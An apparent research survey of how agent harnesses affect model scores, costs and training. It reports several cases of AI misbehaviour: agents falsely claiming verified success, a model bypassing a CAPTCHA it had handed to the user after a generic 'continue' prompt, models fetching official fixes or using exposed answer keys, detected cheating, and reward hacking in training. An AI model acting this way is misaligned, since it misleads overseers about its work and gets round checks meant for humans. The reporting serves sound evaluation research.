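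*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 software tasks in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. GLM-5.3 solved 95.6–96.6% of the tasks and Kimi K3 96.0–97.7%, depending on the harness. Inkling solved 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode. The harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7%, and the task for 32%. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored too close to 100% for their results to differ much between harnesses, so the same harnesses could matter more on harder tasks.

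*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences. It tested eight models in six harnesses on 106 office, data and software tasks. Average scores across the models ranged from 52.4 in OpenClaw to 76.2 in NanoBot, a lightweight harness with a small core loop. The score multiplies task completion by a judge model's rating of the agent's process, and falls to zero if the agent breaks a security rule. Completion alone ranged from 60.0% to 81.6% in the same two harnesses, so the judge's ratings did not create the gap.

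OpenClaw performed well in Agents' Last Exam but came last in Harness-Bench. The two studies used different tasks and settings, and possibly different versions of OpenClaw, so its rank on one benchmark may not hold on another.

In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. Yao and colleagues suggest that stronger models cope better with differences in prompts, tools and error handling. Inkling's results fit this pattern, as do those on TUA-Bench, where the scores of the two models with the highest averages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, varied least. But on Terminal-Bench 4, Claude's scores varied by 27 points, more than any other model's. DeepSeek V4 Pro's varied by only 6 points there, probably because it solved almost nothing in any harness. A model's sensitivity to its harness is therefore easiest to see on tasks that are moderately difficult for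 it.

### What the choice of harness costs

A model's cost can vary far more between harnesses than its score. On Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues paid $4.66 per task to run GPT-6 Astra in Pi, where it solved 60.3% of the tasks, and $19.94 per task in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved 52.4%. DeepSeek Harness called the model 11,879 times, and Pi called it 2,560 times. But a small harness is not always cheaper. Claude cost $20.28 per task in Pi, more than in any other harness, and solved the fewest tasks there.

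Pi was usually cheap to run. On TUA-Bench it had the lowest cost for every model, at $223 in total for all five, compared with $465 for openJiuwen. But openJiuwen scored 5.6 points higher on average, which may be worth the extra money if failed tasks are expensive.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 command-line tasks in the harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and no difference was clearly distinguishable from chance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (with Qwen, around 1.1 million compared with 28,000).

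Goose's low token count is doubtful. Its reported totals imply fewer than 800 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low if every call resends the whole conversation. OpenCode's totals imply about 26,000 per turn. Goose reported only a total, whereas OpenCode and OpenHands reported input and output separately, and Vats and Golev say that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands is safer because both report tokens in the same format. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax.

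Other measurements are closer to these smaller ratios. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* reports that the combination of harness and model could double the cost of a solved coding task, from $0.35 to $0.70. It warns that repetitive loops and caching errors can also greatly affect the bill. Huang and Sun claim that ALE-Claw saves 41% over OpenClaw, but Sun and colleagues list GPT-5.5 costs of $326 for ALE-Claw and $477 for OpenClaw, which imply a saving of 32%.

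Vats and Golev also counted turns in which the agent neither changed a file nor issued a new command. OpenCode averaged about two per task, and Goose averaged 0.2–0.3. Vats and Golev treat these turns as a burden on supervisors, who must wait for and read them. That is plausible for someone who follows the run closely, but some of the turns may contain useful reasoning, and the study did not observe any supervisors.

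### Gaps that come from the measurement

A difference between two harnesses can also come from an error in the evaluation. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) was designed to prevent such errors by running many agents on shared infrastructure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes its first 21,730 runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the data covered 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 harnesses. But agents are expensive to test, so many combinations of model, harness and benchmark are missing. Researchers have to estimate the effect of a harness partly from the models and benchmarks it shares with other harnesses.

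Even on HAL, some harness comparisons were wrong. HAL had run the same models on a customer-service benchmark about airline bookings, using both a harness written for the benchmark and HAL's own general-purpose harness. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traces the reported gap between the two harnesses to errors in the evaluation software. HAL's maintainers reproduced three errors in their own records and disclosed them on the leaderboard within five weeks.

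Some faults affect only certain harnesses. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, Pi and OpenCode gave agents a different version of Node.js from the one the grader used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a module with its version of Node.js and the grader crashed, so the run counted as a failure. Other faults inflate a harness's score. Huang and Sun cite an audit in which some harnesses had exposed the grading files or given the agent an answer key. In one case, replacing the affected runs with runs in a clean harness lowered the success rate from 81.8% to 71.7%.

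Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much a configuration's score would change if it ran again. In the data from Dan and colleagues, 65% of the variation in success remained after accounting for the task, the model, the harness and the pairing of model and harness. That remainder includes both chance and any special fit between a configuration and a particular task, and one run per task is not enough to separate the two.

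The settings also differed between harnesses. All of the harnesses requested "high" reasoning effort, but this label can mean different amounts of thinking. Tools, compaction and turn limits followed each harness's defaults, with some exceptions for OpenHands and openJiuwen. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores which part of a harness caused a difference. Li and colleagues read the trajectories to look for causes.

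### How the harnesses handled failed steps

The researchers first chose ten pairs of Terminal-Bench 4 runs, in which the same model attempted the same task in OpenHands and in Pi. They found 192 points at which something had visibly failed and the agent could respond. In 180 cases, the model started the response without a prompt from the harness. Its most common response was to diagnose the problem or make a targeted repair, which resolved 116 of 133 failures. Models repeated the failed action only 11 times, and seven of those times were in a single run.

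This is good evidence that current models don't need a harness to tell them to respond to an error. But they do need to see the error. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 of its runs on TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4 ended stuck on a command that never returned. The other harnesses would have stopped such a command.

In one of these runs, the agent had to move a text box to the left in the image editor GIMP. Kimi K3 sent GIMP a script without the final command to quit, so the program kept waiting for input. In Pi, the model received no further output, and the run reached its 40-minute limit without producing an image.

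Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen on its third attempt, after using the error messages from two crashes to simplify its script. The script hung, but openJiuwen stopped it after 300 seconds and returned a timeout error. Kimi then identified the missing command, found that GIMP had already written the image, and checked the result pixel by pixel. It completed the task in 11 minutes. Kimi was lucky that the output already existed, but it was able to discover this because the time limit had ended the hung attempt.

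GPT-6 Astra needed this protection less because it set its own time limits on 56–67% of its shell commands in Pi, which may partly explain why it did so well there. A default time limit would still have stopped some of the commands it ran without one, and would have done little harm.

OpenHands' stuck detector had a worse record. It ended 55 runs, and only one scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi had repeatedly submitted file edits without the required new text. This happened in about one in six of Kimi's OpenHands runs. On a task to repair payment software, Kimi had finished its design when it made the same malformed edit four times. OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code, while the same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen.

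Some of these runs might have repeated the error until time ran out, so a low score after an early ending doesn't prove that the detector was wrong. But Kimi didn't make this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Li and colleagues recommend that a harness return a clear description of the missing argument and warn the model before ending the run. A developer could make both changes and keep the detector.

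When a model's reply reached the maximum output length, Pi ended the run, whereas openJiuwen kept the partial reasoning and prompted the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them finished with scores above zero, though some may already have earned partial credit before the interruption. Li and colleagues compared six of Kimi's openJiuwen runs with its Pi runs on the same tasks and judged the resumption decisive in two.

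Connection errors also cut off replies in 25 of Kimi's 62 Pi runs on Terminal-Bench 4, and Li and colleagues scored these runs as failures. It is reasonable to expect a harness to cope with a lost connection. Still, Kimi's 11.1% in Pi partly reflects how often the provider's service failed during the test, and another user might have a more reliable connection.

These mechanisms explain much of why Kimi did better in openJiuwen. Li and colleagues give no equally specific explanation for Claude's 27-point drop from OpenHands to Pi. The 34 blocked commands were spread over 915 runs, so they probably account for only a small part of the drop.

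### Why asking for another check did not help

Incorrect reports of success were a larger problem for Kimi in openJiuwen than lost progress. Of the 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks it failed, 35 ended with a final report, and in every report the agent claimed to have verified all the requirements. In three of these runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something other than its own work. Lost progress was rarely a problem, since the harness compacted the conversation in only one of the 63 runs and the summary preserved the important results.

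One task was to design a chip for an 8-bit game console whose simulated picture had to match a reference image exactly. Kimi did not have the reference image, so it wrote its own software model of the console and compared the chip's output with that. In openJiuwen, genuine repairs cut the mismatch more than a hundredfold, but some errors remained. The agent then compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its software model, found no differences and reported a perfect match.

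openJiuwen asked for a final check, and the agent spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty comparison. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440 and gave the task a score of zero. In DeepSeek Harness, the same model had also written its own test, but it removed the remaining defect and passed. One success in another harness doesn't show that the harness caused the better decision.

The request to re-check appeared in 54 of Kimi's 63 Terminal-Bench 4 runs, but it added no new evidence and did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs that Li and colleagues read. The separate acceptance check described earlier caught most wrong results on simulated shop tasks, which suggests that a separate check can work better than a reminder. On the console task, even a separate check would probably have needed a better test.

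### When the harness overrode a request for help

GPT-6 Astra attempted a TUA-Bench task about coffee makers in Pi, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen. In all three, the model reached a CAPTCHA, stopped and asked the user to complete it. Pi and DeepSeek Harness ended the run at that point, and both runs scored zero.

openJiuwen treated the request as an unfinished turn and twice sent the message "Continue working on the original task". The model then got past the CAPTCHA itself and completed the task, for which it received full marks. The message did not mention the CAPTCHA or give permission to bypass it.

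A developer who compared the three harnesses by score alone would conclude that openJiuwen's continuation rule helped. Li and colleagues warn against using such a run as a training example merely because it earned the highest reward. They recommend giving the harness an explicit way to hand a step to a person, similar to the question tool described earlier. On TUA-Bench, openJiuwen sent its continuation message in nine of GPT's 120 runs. Of those nine, only the CAPTCHA task had an outcome that differed from both Pi's and DeepSeek Harness's because of the message.

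## Comparisons across model generations and sizes

If stronger models need less software around them, the advantage of a full harness over a minimal loop should shrink with each new generation. Coding agents provide the longest record for testing this, because researchers have run many models and several harnesses on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

### From AutoGPT to mini-SWE-agent

AutoGPT's free loop usually stalled with 2023 models. SWE-agent (2024) kept the loop but relied on file-viewing and editing tools designed for language models. Agentless, released later that year, dropped the loop. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, a program leads the model through fixed stages of locating the bug, repairing it and validating the repair. With DeepSeek V3, Agentless solved 42% of the bugs.

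mini-SWE-agent (2025) returned to the loop and removed SWE-agent's special tools. With only a shell and Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 65% of the bugs, compared with about 70% that Anthropic reported with its own harness. SWE-bench's maintainers use this loop to compare models on equal terms and do not tune it for higher scores, so a loop this simple might do better still.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) collects leaderboard results for Claude models in several harnesses. The table gives the percentage of bugs solved. "Tools" is the leaderboard's name for one harness.

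| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 62.4 | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | 69.0 | 70.4 | 72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6 | – | – | 73.2 |

OpenHands' lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4. Some decline in points is inevitable, because a better model leaves fewer failures for a harness to prevent. But the share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that OpenHands prevented also fell, from 29% to 16%. For the Tools harness, that share fell only from 22% to 21%, and was 17% with Claude Opus 4.

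### The same loop in 2026

mini-SWE-agent's score kept rising with newer models, to 78.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, 82.0% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 82.6% with GPT-5.5. The loop itself changed a little in the meantime. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses tool calls, and SWE-bench warns that results from the two may not be comparable.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark without internet access. In mini-SWE-agent, it solved 37 of the 45 hardest tasks and 93.1% of a random sample of 391 other tasks, which implies about 92% overall. On the same 391 tasks, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.4% in OpenCode. Claude Code's two-point lead was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it disappeared on the hardest tasks, where the model solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode.

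A benchmark with so few unsolved tasks can no longer show a large advantage for any harness. Its scores also depend on whether the agent can reach the internet. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs.

They also reran the same model in the same harness, a control missing from Li and colleagues' 66 comparisons. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. Many of the differences in single-run comparisons could therefore be due to chance.

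The seven models tested covered a wide range of ability, but the weaker ones did not benefit more from a full harness. The weakest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 15 and 13 of the hardest tasks in its two runs in mini-SWE-agent, 11 and 10 in Claude Code, and 11 and 11 in OpenCode. Across four models on the larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

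Individual pairings did show larger effects. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it did not resume replies that had reached the output limit. mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, and 11 of its 45 runs with the same model on the hardest tasks ended with a full context window. Most of these were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses, so compaction would have rescued fewer than 11 runs.

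The type of task can matter as much as the model. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports scores averaged over four models on a sample of tasks. mini-SWE-agent scored higher than OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified (89.1% to 81.2%) but lower on the harder SWE-bench Pro (76.4% to 79.3%).

### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

METR's time horizons influence many forecasts of AI progress, so it matters whether its harnesses hold models back. METR mostly uses two harnesses, a simple ReAct loop and Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one model call suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and a further group rates the proposals so the harness can carry out the best one.

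In February 2026, METR compared these harnesses with the vendors' products by running Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR first estimated Opus 4.5's at about 4 hours 49 minutes. To test whether the harness mattered, METR repeatedly resampled the results and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

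These percentages indicate which harness was probably ahead, but not by how much, and a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed. According to METR's January release, its enlarged suite has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The GPT-5 result is also weak evidence about minimal loops, because Codex is a simple loop with a long prompt and Triframe is the more complicated of the two.

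METR checked whether the vendors' products had run out of tokens. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its horizon. The trajectories suggested other problems. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 noticed at the last step of its four-step plan that its solution was poor but still submitted it.

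Critics in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attribute much of the practical progress of 2025 to Claude Code and Codex, and object that METR doesn't test them. But METR had been trying Claude Code with earlier models since April 2025 and had seen no major improvement. Both sides may be partly right, because a harness could make an agent much more useful to a programmer without helping it finish longer tasks alone. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, checking the work as it proceeds, while agents in its tests get no human input.

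*Harness or Model?* (2026), a later study of newer models, also found no clear advantage for vendors' harnesses. It compared each vendor's harness with a neutral one on 80 private coding tasks. The vendor's harness scored 1.25 points lower with Claude Opus 4.8 (95% interval −10.0 to 7.5) and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5 (−4.4 to 6.9). These intervals are wide enough to include differences a developer would care about.

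Time horizons have become less useful for answering this question. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its June 2026 time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness.

### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Developers constantly change full harnesses, and users expect each release to improve the agent. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* by running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a harness for Alibaba's Qwen models, all with the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. Each release made two attempts at each of 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

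The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the bugs, with no significant trend. The rank correlation between release order and success rate, which would be 1 if every release beat the one before, was 0.21 (p = 0.23). With 35 releases, the 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.51, so a modest improvement is still possible. Token use rose much more clearly, from an average of 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. The opening prompt had become about 8% longer, runs took 18% more turns, and the harness sent the longer prompt again on every turn.

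In one update, developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Token use rose by 52%, while the success rate stayed at 26%. The new code passed all the project's automated tests, which did not catch the increase because none of them measured how the agent behaved.

The developers were working on more than bug repair. One large change, for example, added support for more interface languages. The model also stayed the same throughout, so features that only a stronger model could use could not have helped. Liu and Han found similar results with a stronger model, though. Claude Opus 5 solved the same number of the 45 hardest tasks, to within one, in a year-old release of Claude Code as in a current one. Removing the file-editing tools or the shell made equally little difference. A test on 45 tasks can detect only large effects, but a year of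 development evidently had no large effect on this kind of work.

Developing a harness for a single application can improve performance on that application. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about sports data. Its developers used records of failures to revise the prompts and skills through 30 versions. The system's score on a fixed set of questions rose from 78.2 to 89.0, although some updates fixed one kind of failure and made other answers worse. Criteria specific to the application made up 70% of the score, so the gain may not carry over to other uses.

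### Where stronger models gained more

Hu and colleagues also ran ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 bugs from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead narrowed from about 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek models, the lead was small for the early R1, larger for the intermediate versions and only 0.6 points for V4-Pro, which solved 34.3% of the bugs in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

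The Qwen decline is weak evidence by itself. If two runs have different outcomes on 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's reruns, each lead has a standard error of about 2 points. The two leads differ by 3.3 points, which is then only slightly more than the standard error of that difference.

A harness's lead would also grow and then shrink if the harness helped every model equally. Suppose it always adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success. It would then raise a 5% success rate to 8%, a 50% rate to 62% and a 95% rate to 97%, so the gain in percentage points would be largest for a model of middling ability. This could explain why harnesses now differ so little on SWE-bench Verified, but it does not explain the result for DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose score of 34% leaves plenty of room for improvement.

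On more open-ended work, the pattern reversed. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a whole program from scratch. It can run the original to see how it behaves, and hidden tests then compare the two programs. In a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models did consistently better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues then ran two strong models on all 200 tasks and obtained these scores.

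| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent with five kinds of added parts | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

They also added the parts one at a time. Tools for reading, writing and finding files raised the scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points. Subagents for studying the original program, comparing outputs and reviewing the submission raised the scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. General-purpose subagents for design, coding and testing lowered both scores. The useful subagents therefore added a method suited to this benchmark, and dividing the work the same way might not help elsewhere.

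Compaction lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. Hu and colleagues think it discarded requirements that the agents needed later. But the agents also took 41% and 62% fewer steps with compaction, so some of the loss may have come from stopping too early.

The added parts changed how much the agent explored the original program before writing its own version. When rebuilding jq, a program for processing data files, the agent in the plain loop ran the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. With all the parts, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. For the calendar program calcurse, the agent tried the original only three times before it started writing in the plain loop, but 45 times with all the parts, and its test result improved from 62% to 75%. These strong models could write the code but misjudged how much to explore first. However, Hu and colleagues ran all the models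 with reasoning turned off, and a reasoning model might plan its exploration better even without the added parts.

The same limitation applies to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), by an independent researcher who is not the Starace of PaperBench. GAIA is a set of questions that require web research, file reading and calculation. Starace predicted that better models would depend less on the harness, then ran five models in a ReAct loop and in two harnesses that plan before acting. On the easier questions, the results roughly fit the prediction. The gap between the best and worst harness was 23 points for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4 for GPT-5.5.

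On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 had a gap of 28 points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, and 14 points when those runs counted as failures. Better search may also account for some of the apparent gain from planning, because the planning harnesses had a web search tool while the ReAct loop had a web browser instead.

Specialized knowledge can also give a strong model a large gain. *SpatialBench* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on analyzing data about where genes are active in tissue. The model scored 38.4% in a slightly modified minimal harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in Latch, a harness built for this kind of work. Within Claude Code, switching from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet lowered the score by only 3 points.

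### Models small enough for a home computer

The Gemma 4 exception in the Malena study and the wider variation among weaker models in Harness-Bench suggest that small models are likely to depend most on their harness. The smallest models are the hardest test of this idea because they may be unable to use what a harness offers. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A model with fewer than about five billion parameters fits on an ordinary graphics card.

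Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, present a harness for small models. They argue that it must provide the control that a large model provides for itself, such as detecting that a file it was asked to write does not exist. In the October study, they ran four models in Mingbird and three other harnesses on 18 tasks that each required finished files. Mingbird averaged 0.886 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. With a two-billion-parameter model, agents in the other harnesses barely attempted the work, and 53 of their 54 runs ended within two minutes, although they had at least 90 minutes.

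In November, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) compared Mingbird with four harnesses on smaller models. The table gives average scores, counting any run that reached its time limit as zero.

| Parameters | Mingbird | Pi | Goose | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.372 | 0.295 | 0.029 |
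| 3.7 billion | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.718 | 0.632 | 0.150 |

Whether Mingbird's advantage shrinks as models get larger depends on which harness it is compared with. Excluding the 3.7-billion-parameter model, which comes from a different family, its lead over Pi falls from 0.49 to 0.18 to 0.08 as size increases. Its lead over mini-SWE-agent goes from 0.65 to 0.56 to 0.82, because the smallest models could rarely produce replies in the format mini-SWE-agent requires, and the larger one still mostly failed to. The tasks also became too easy for the largest model, with which Mingbird and Goose both had perfect scores on eight of the 18. Wang and Huang conclude that four sizes are too few to show whether the effect of a harness grows or shrinks with model size.

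The results do show that a minimal loop helps only models that can reliably write valid commands. Wang and Huang cite another study of models with two to three billion parameters in which a minimal shell could be worse than asking the model for the answer directly. The problem on ProgramBench was different, because the weaker models could operate OpenCode but did not do better in it.

Wang and Huang developed Mingbird and wrote the tasks themselves. They designed it for small models, while most of the competing harnesses were not designed for them. Its scores also vary a lot between runs. With the 0.75-billion-parameter model, the same setup scored 0.664, 0.503 and 0.431 in three runs. Its lead over Goose was steadier, at 0.42 in both the original run and a repeat on the ten tasks they could compare.

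Their attempts to find the source of the advantage gave mixed results. Mingbird runs checks on the files and rejects a model's claim that the work is finished if they fail. In October, turning off five of the six checks lowered the score by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). In November, the two smallest models scored 0.080 and 0.117 higher with all six turned off, and the larger models' scores hardly changed. None of the November differences was distinguishable from zero.

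When Wang and Huang removed a rule that blocks repeated actions, the smallest model's score fell by 0.411, and eight of the 18 tasks ended with no files. The rule intercepts the repeated call, whereas OpenHands' stuck detector ends the run. Wang and Huang tested the removal only on the smallest model, so the rule's value for larger models is unknown.

The minimal loop's stopping rule is also less reliable with small models. Across all five harnesses, 127 of 357 runs left behind none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally with no sign of an error. The share of runs that left behind no required files was 6% in Mingbird and 69% in mini-SWE-agent.

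Whether a larger model or a better harness improves scores more depends on the model sizes compared, even within this narrow range. Mingbird's worst repeat with the 0.75-billion model outscored every other harness running the 1.9-billion model. But Pi with the 4.7-billion model scored 0.893, well above Mingbird with the 1.9-billion model.

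## Experiments on training models inside a harness

A model that plans, tests its work and recovers from errors in a minimal loop may have learned those habits in a fuller harness. Developers now train models for agent work with reinforcement learning. The model acts through a harness, a program scores the outcome, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful behavior more likely.

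### How outside rules become habits

In a widely used method called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the software compares it with the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a value of about 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the successful attempts and lowers it for those in the failed attempts. It skips tool output because the model did not write it. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every value is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

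In this kind of training, the model learns from its own attempts, and nobody has to label which steps were good. If attempts in which the model reruns the tests succeed more often, it learns to rerun them more often, and a harness rule requiring it becomes redundant. This differs from the distillation experiments described earlier, in which a student copied records of a search procedure. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports that such training mainly made agents more reliable. The agents checked their own actions, used more of the tools each task needed and completed plans with several steps.

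The same mechanism can also leave a model dependent on its harness. If the harness always runs the tests and returns any failures, attempts in which the model also runs them do no better, so training doesn't encourage the model to run them itself. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem, "control-flow overfitting", in which a model relies on the training harness's prompts to decide when to reflect and when to stop, and fails to plan by itself in a harness without them.

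### Training with sparse or detailed instructions

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, varied the harness during training and then changed the tools. They used ALFWorld, the text game from the ReAct experiments, in which an agent has 13 tools for doing household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a table.

The low-effort harness describes each tool in one line. The middle one also lists, at every step, the tools that would work at that moment. The high-effort one adds detailed tool descriptions and a reminder of what the agent is carrying. All three use the same loop and differ only in the information they give the model. The low-effort harness is therefore "minimal" in a different sense from the minimal loop, which has little control structure.

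Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, separately in each harness. They used GRPO and GiGPO, which also compares individual steps that start from the same situation. They then tested the agents with renamed tools, and with the 13 tools merged into five, so that `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The prompt always described the current tools. The table gives the 7B model's success rates in percent on 274 test tasks, averaged over three seeds.

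| Training | Harness | Original tools | Renamed tools | Merged tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| None | Middle | 16.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| None | High | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Low | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | Middle | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO | High | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Low | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| GiGPO | Middle | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| GiGPO | High | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

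Renaming the tools did little harm, but merging them badly hurt the agents trained in the low-effort harness. The agent trained with GRPO did worse than the untrained model. For the agent trained with GiGPO, 81% of calls were malformed, and many used tool names that did not exist in either version, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, even though the correct names were in the prompt. The agent trained in the high-effort harness used the correct format in 96% of its calls, though about a third of those calls were impossible in the current situation.

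It is less clear which information protected the agents. When the tools were merged, the middle harness did best with GRPO, but with GiGPO it barely beat the low-effort harness, even though it listed the valid tool names at every step. The agents also kept their harnesses during the test, so some of the better harnesses' advantage comes from the information they provided then, which also helped the untrained model.

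Detailed harnesses also helped agents generalize to other tasks. When Kim and colleagues trained the 7B model with GiGPO only on tasks that involve moving two objects, it solved 28.8% of all test tasks with the low-effort harness and 73.4% with the high-effort one.

Supplying the information only after training sometimes did not help. The 7B agent trained with GRPO in the low-effort harness scored 55.6% there and 55.4% in the high-effort harness, while an agent trained in the high-effort harness scored 77.9% in it. With GiGPO, the gap was only 4.7 points. An ablation that adds a part to a finished model's harness can therefore show no gain from a part that might have helped a model trained with it.

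These experiments used small models on short tasks, and the list of valid tools came from the simulator's internal state, which a real harness often can't read. However, Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated web shop, where changing the tools cut a low-effort agent's success rate from 54.7% to 33.5%.

### Training through unmodified harnesses

Training a model inside a harness such as Codex or Claude Code is awkward because the training software needs the exact tokens the model produced and their probabilities, but the harness handles only text. Rewriting the harness inside the training software could change the behavior the model is supposed to learn. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) avoids rewriting the harness by putting a relay program between it and the model.

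The harness runs as usual, except that its settings list the relay's address in place of the model's. The relay translates each request, sends it to a local model server, records the tokens and probabilities, and returns the reply in the harness's format. When the run ends, separate software tests the agent's changes in a fresh copy of the project and assigns the reward.

One run can involve hundreds of model calls, so Polar joins calls into a single training record as long as each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A compaction or a subagent starts a new record. Over three training steps, this reduced the number of records from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 190 minutes to 35. Xu and colleagues also tried giving every separate call the reward of the whole run, but this led to significant reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task.

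They trained Qwen3.5-4B separately in four harnesses on 293 programming tasks and tested each resulting model in its own training harness on SWE-bench Verified.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

Before training, the same model solved nine times as many bugs in Qwen Code, the harness made for Qwen models, as in Codex, so it could evidently fix many bugs that it failed to fix in Codex. Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain from training to the model's unfamiliarity with Codex's tools, context handling and way of submitting changes. Most of the 22.6-point gain therefore probably came from adapting to the harness rather than from better programming. A low score in a harness that a model has never used is weak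 evidence about the quality of the harness itself.

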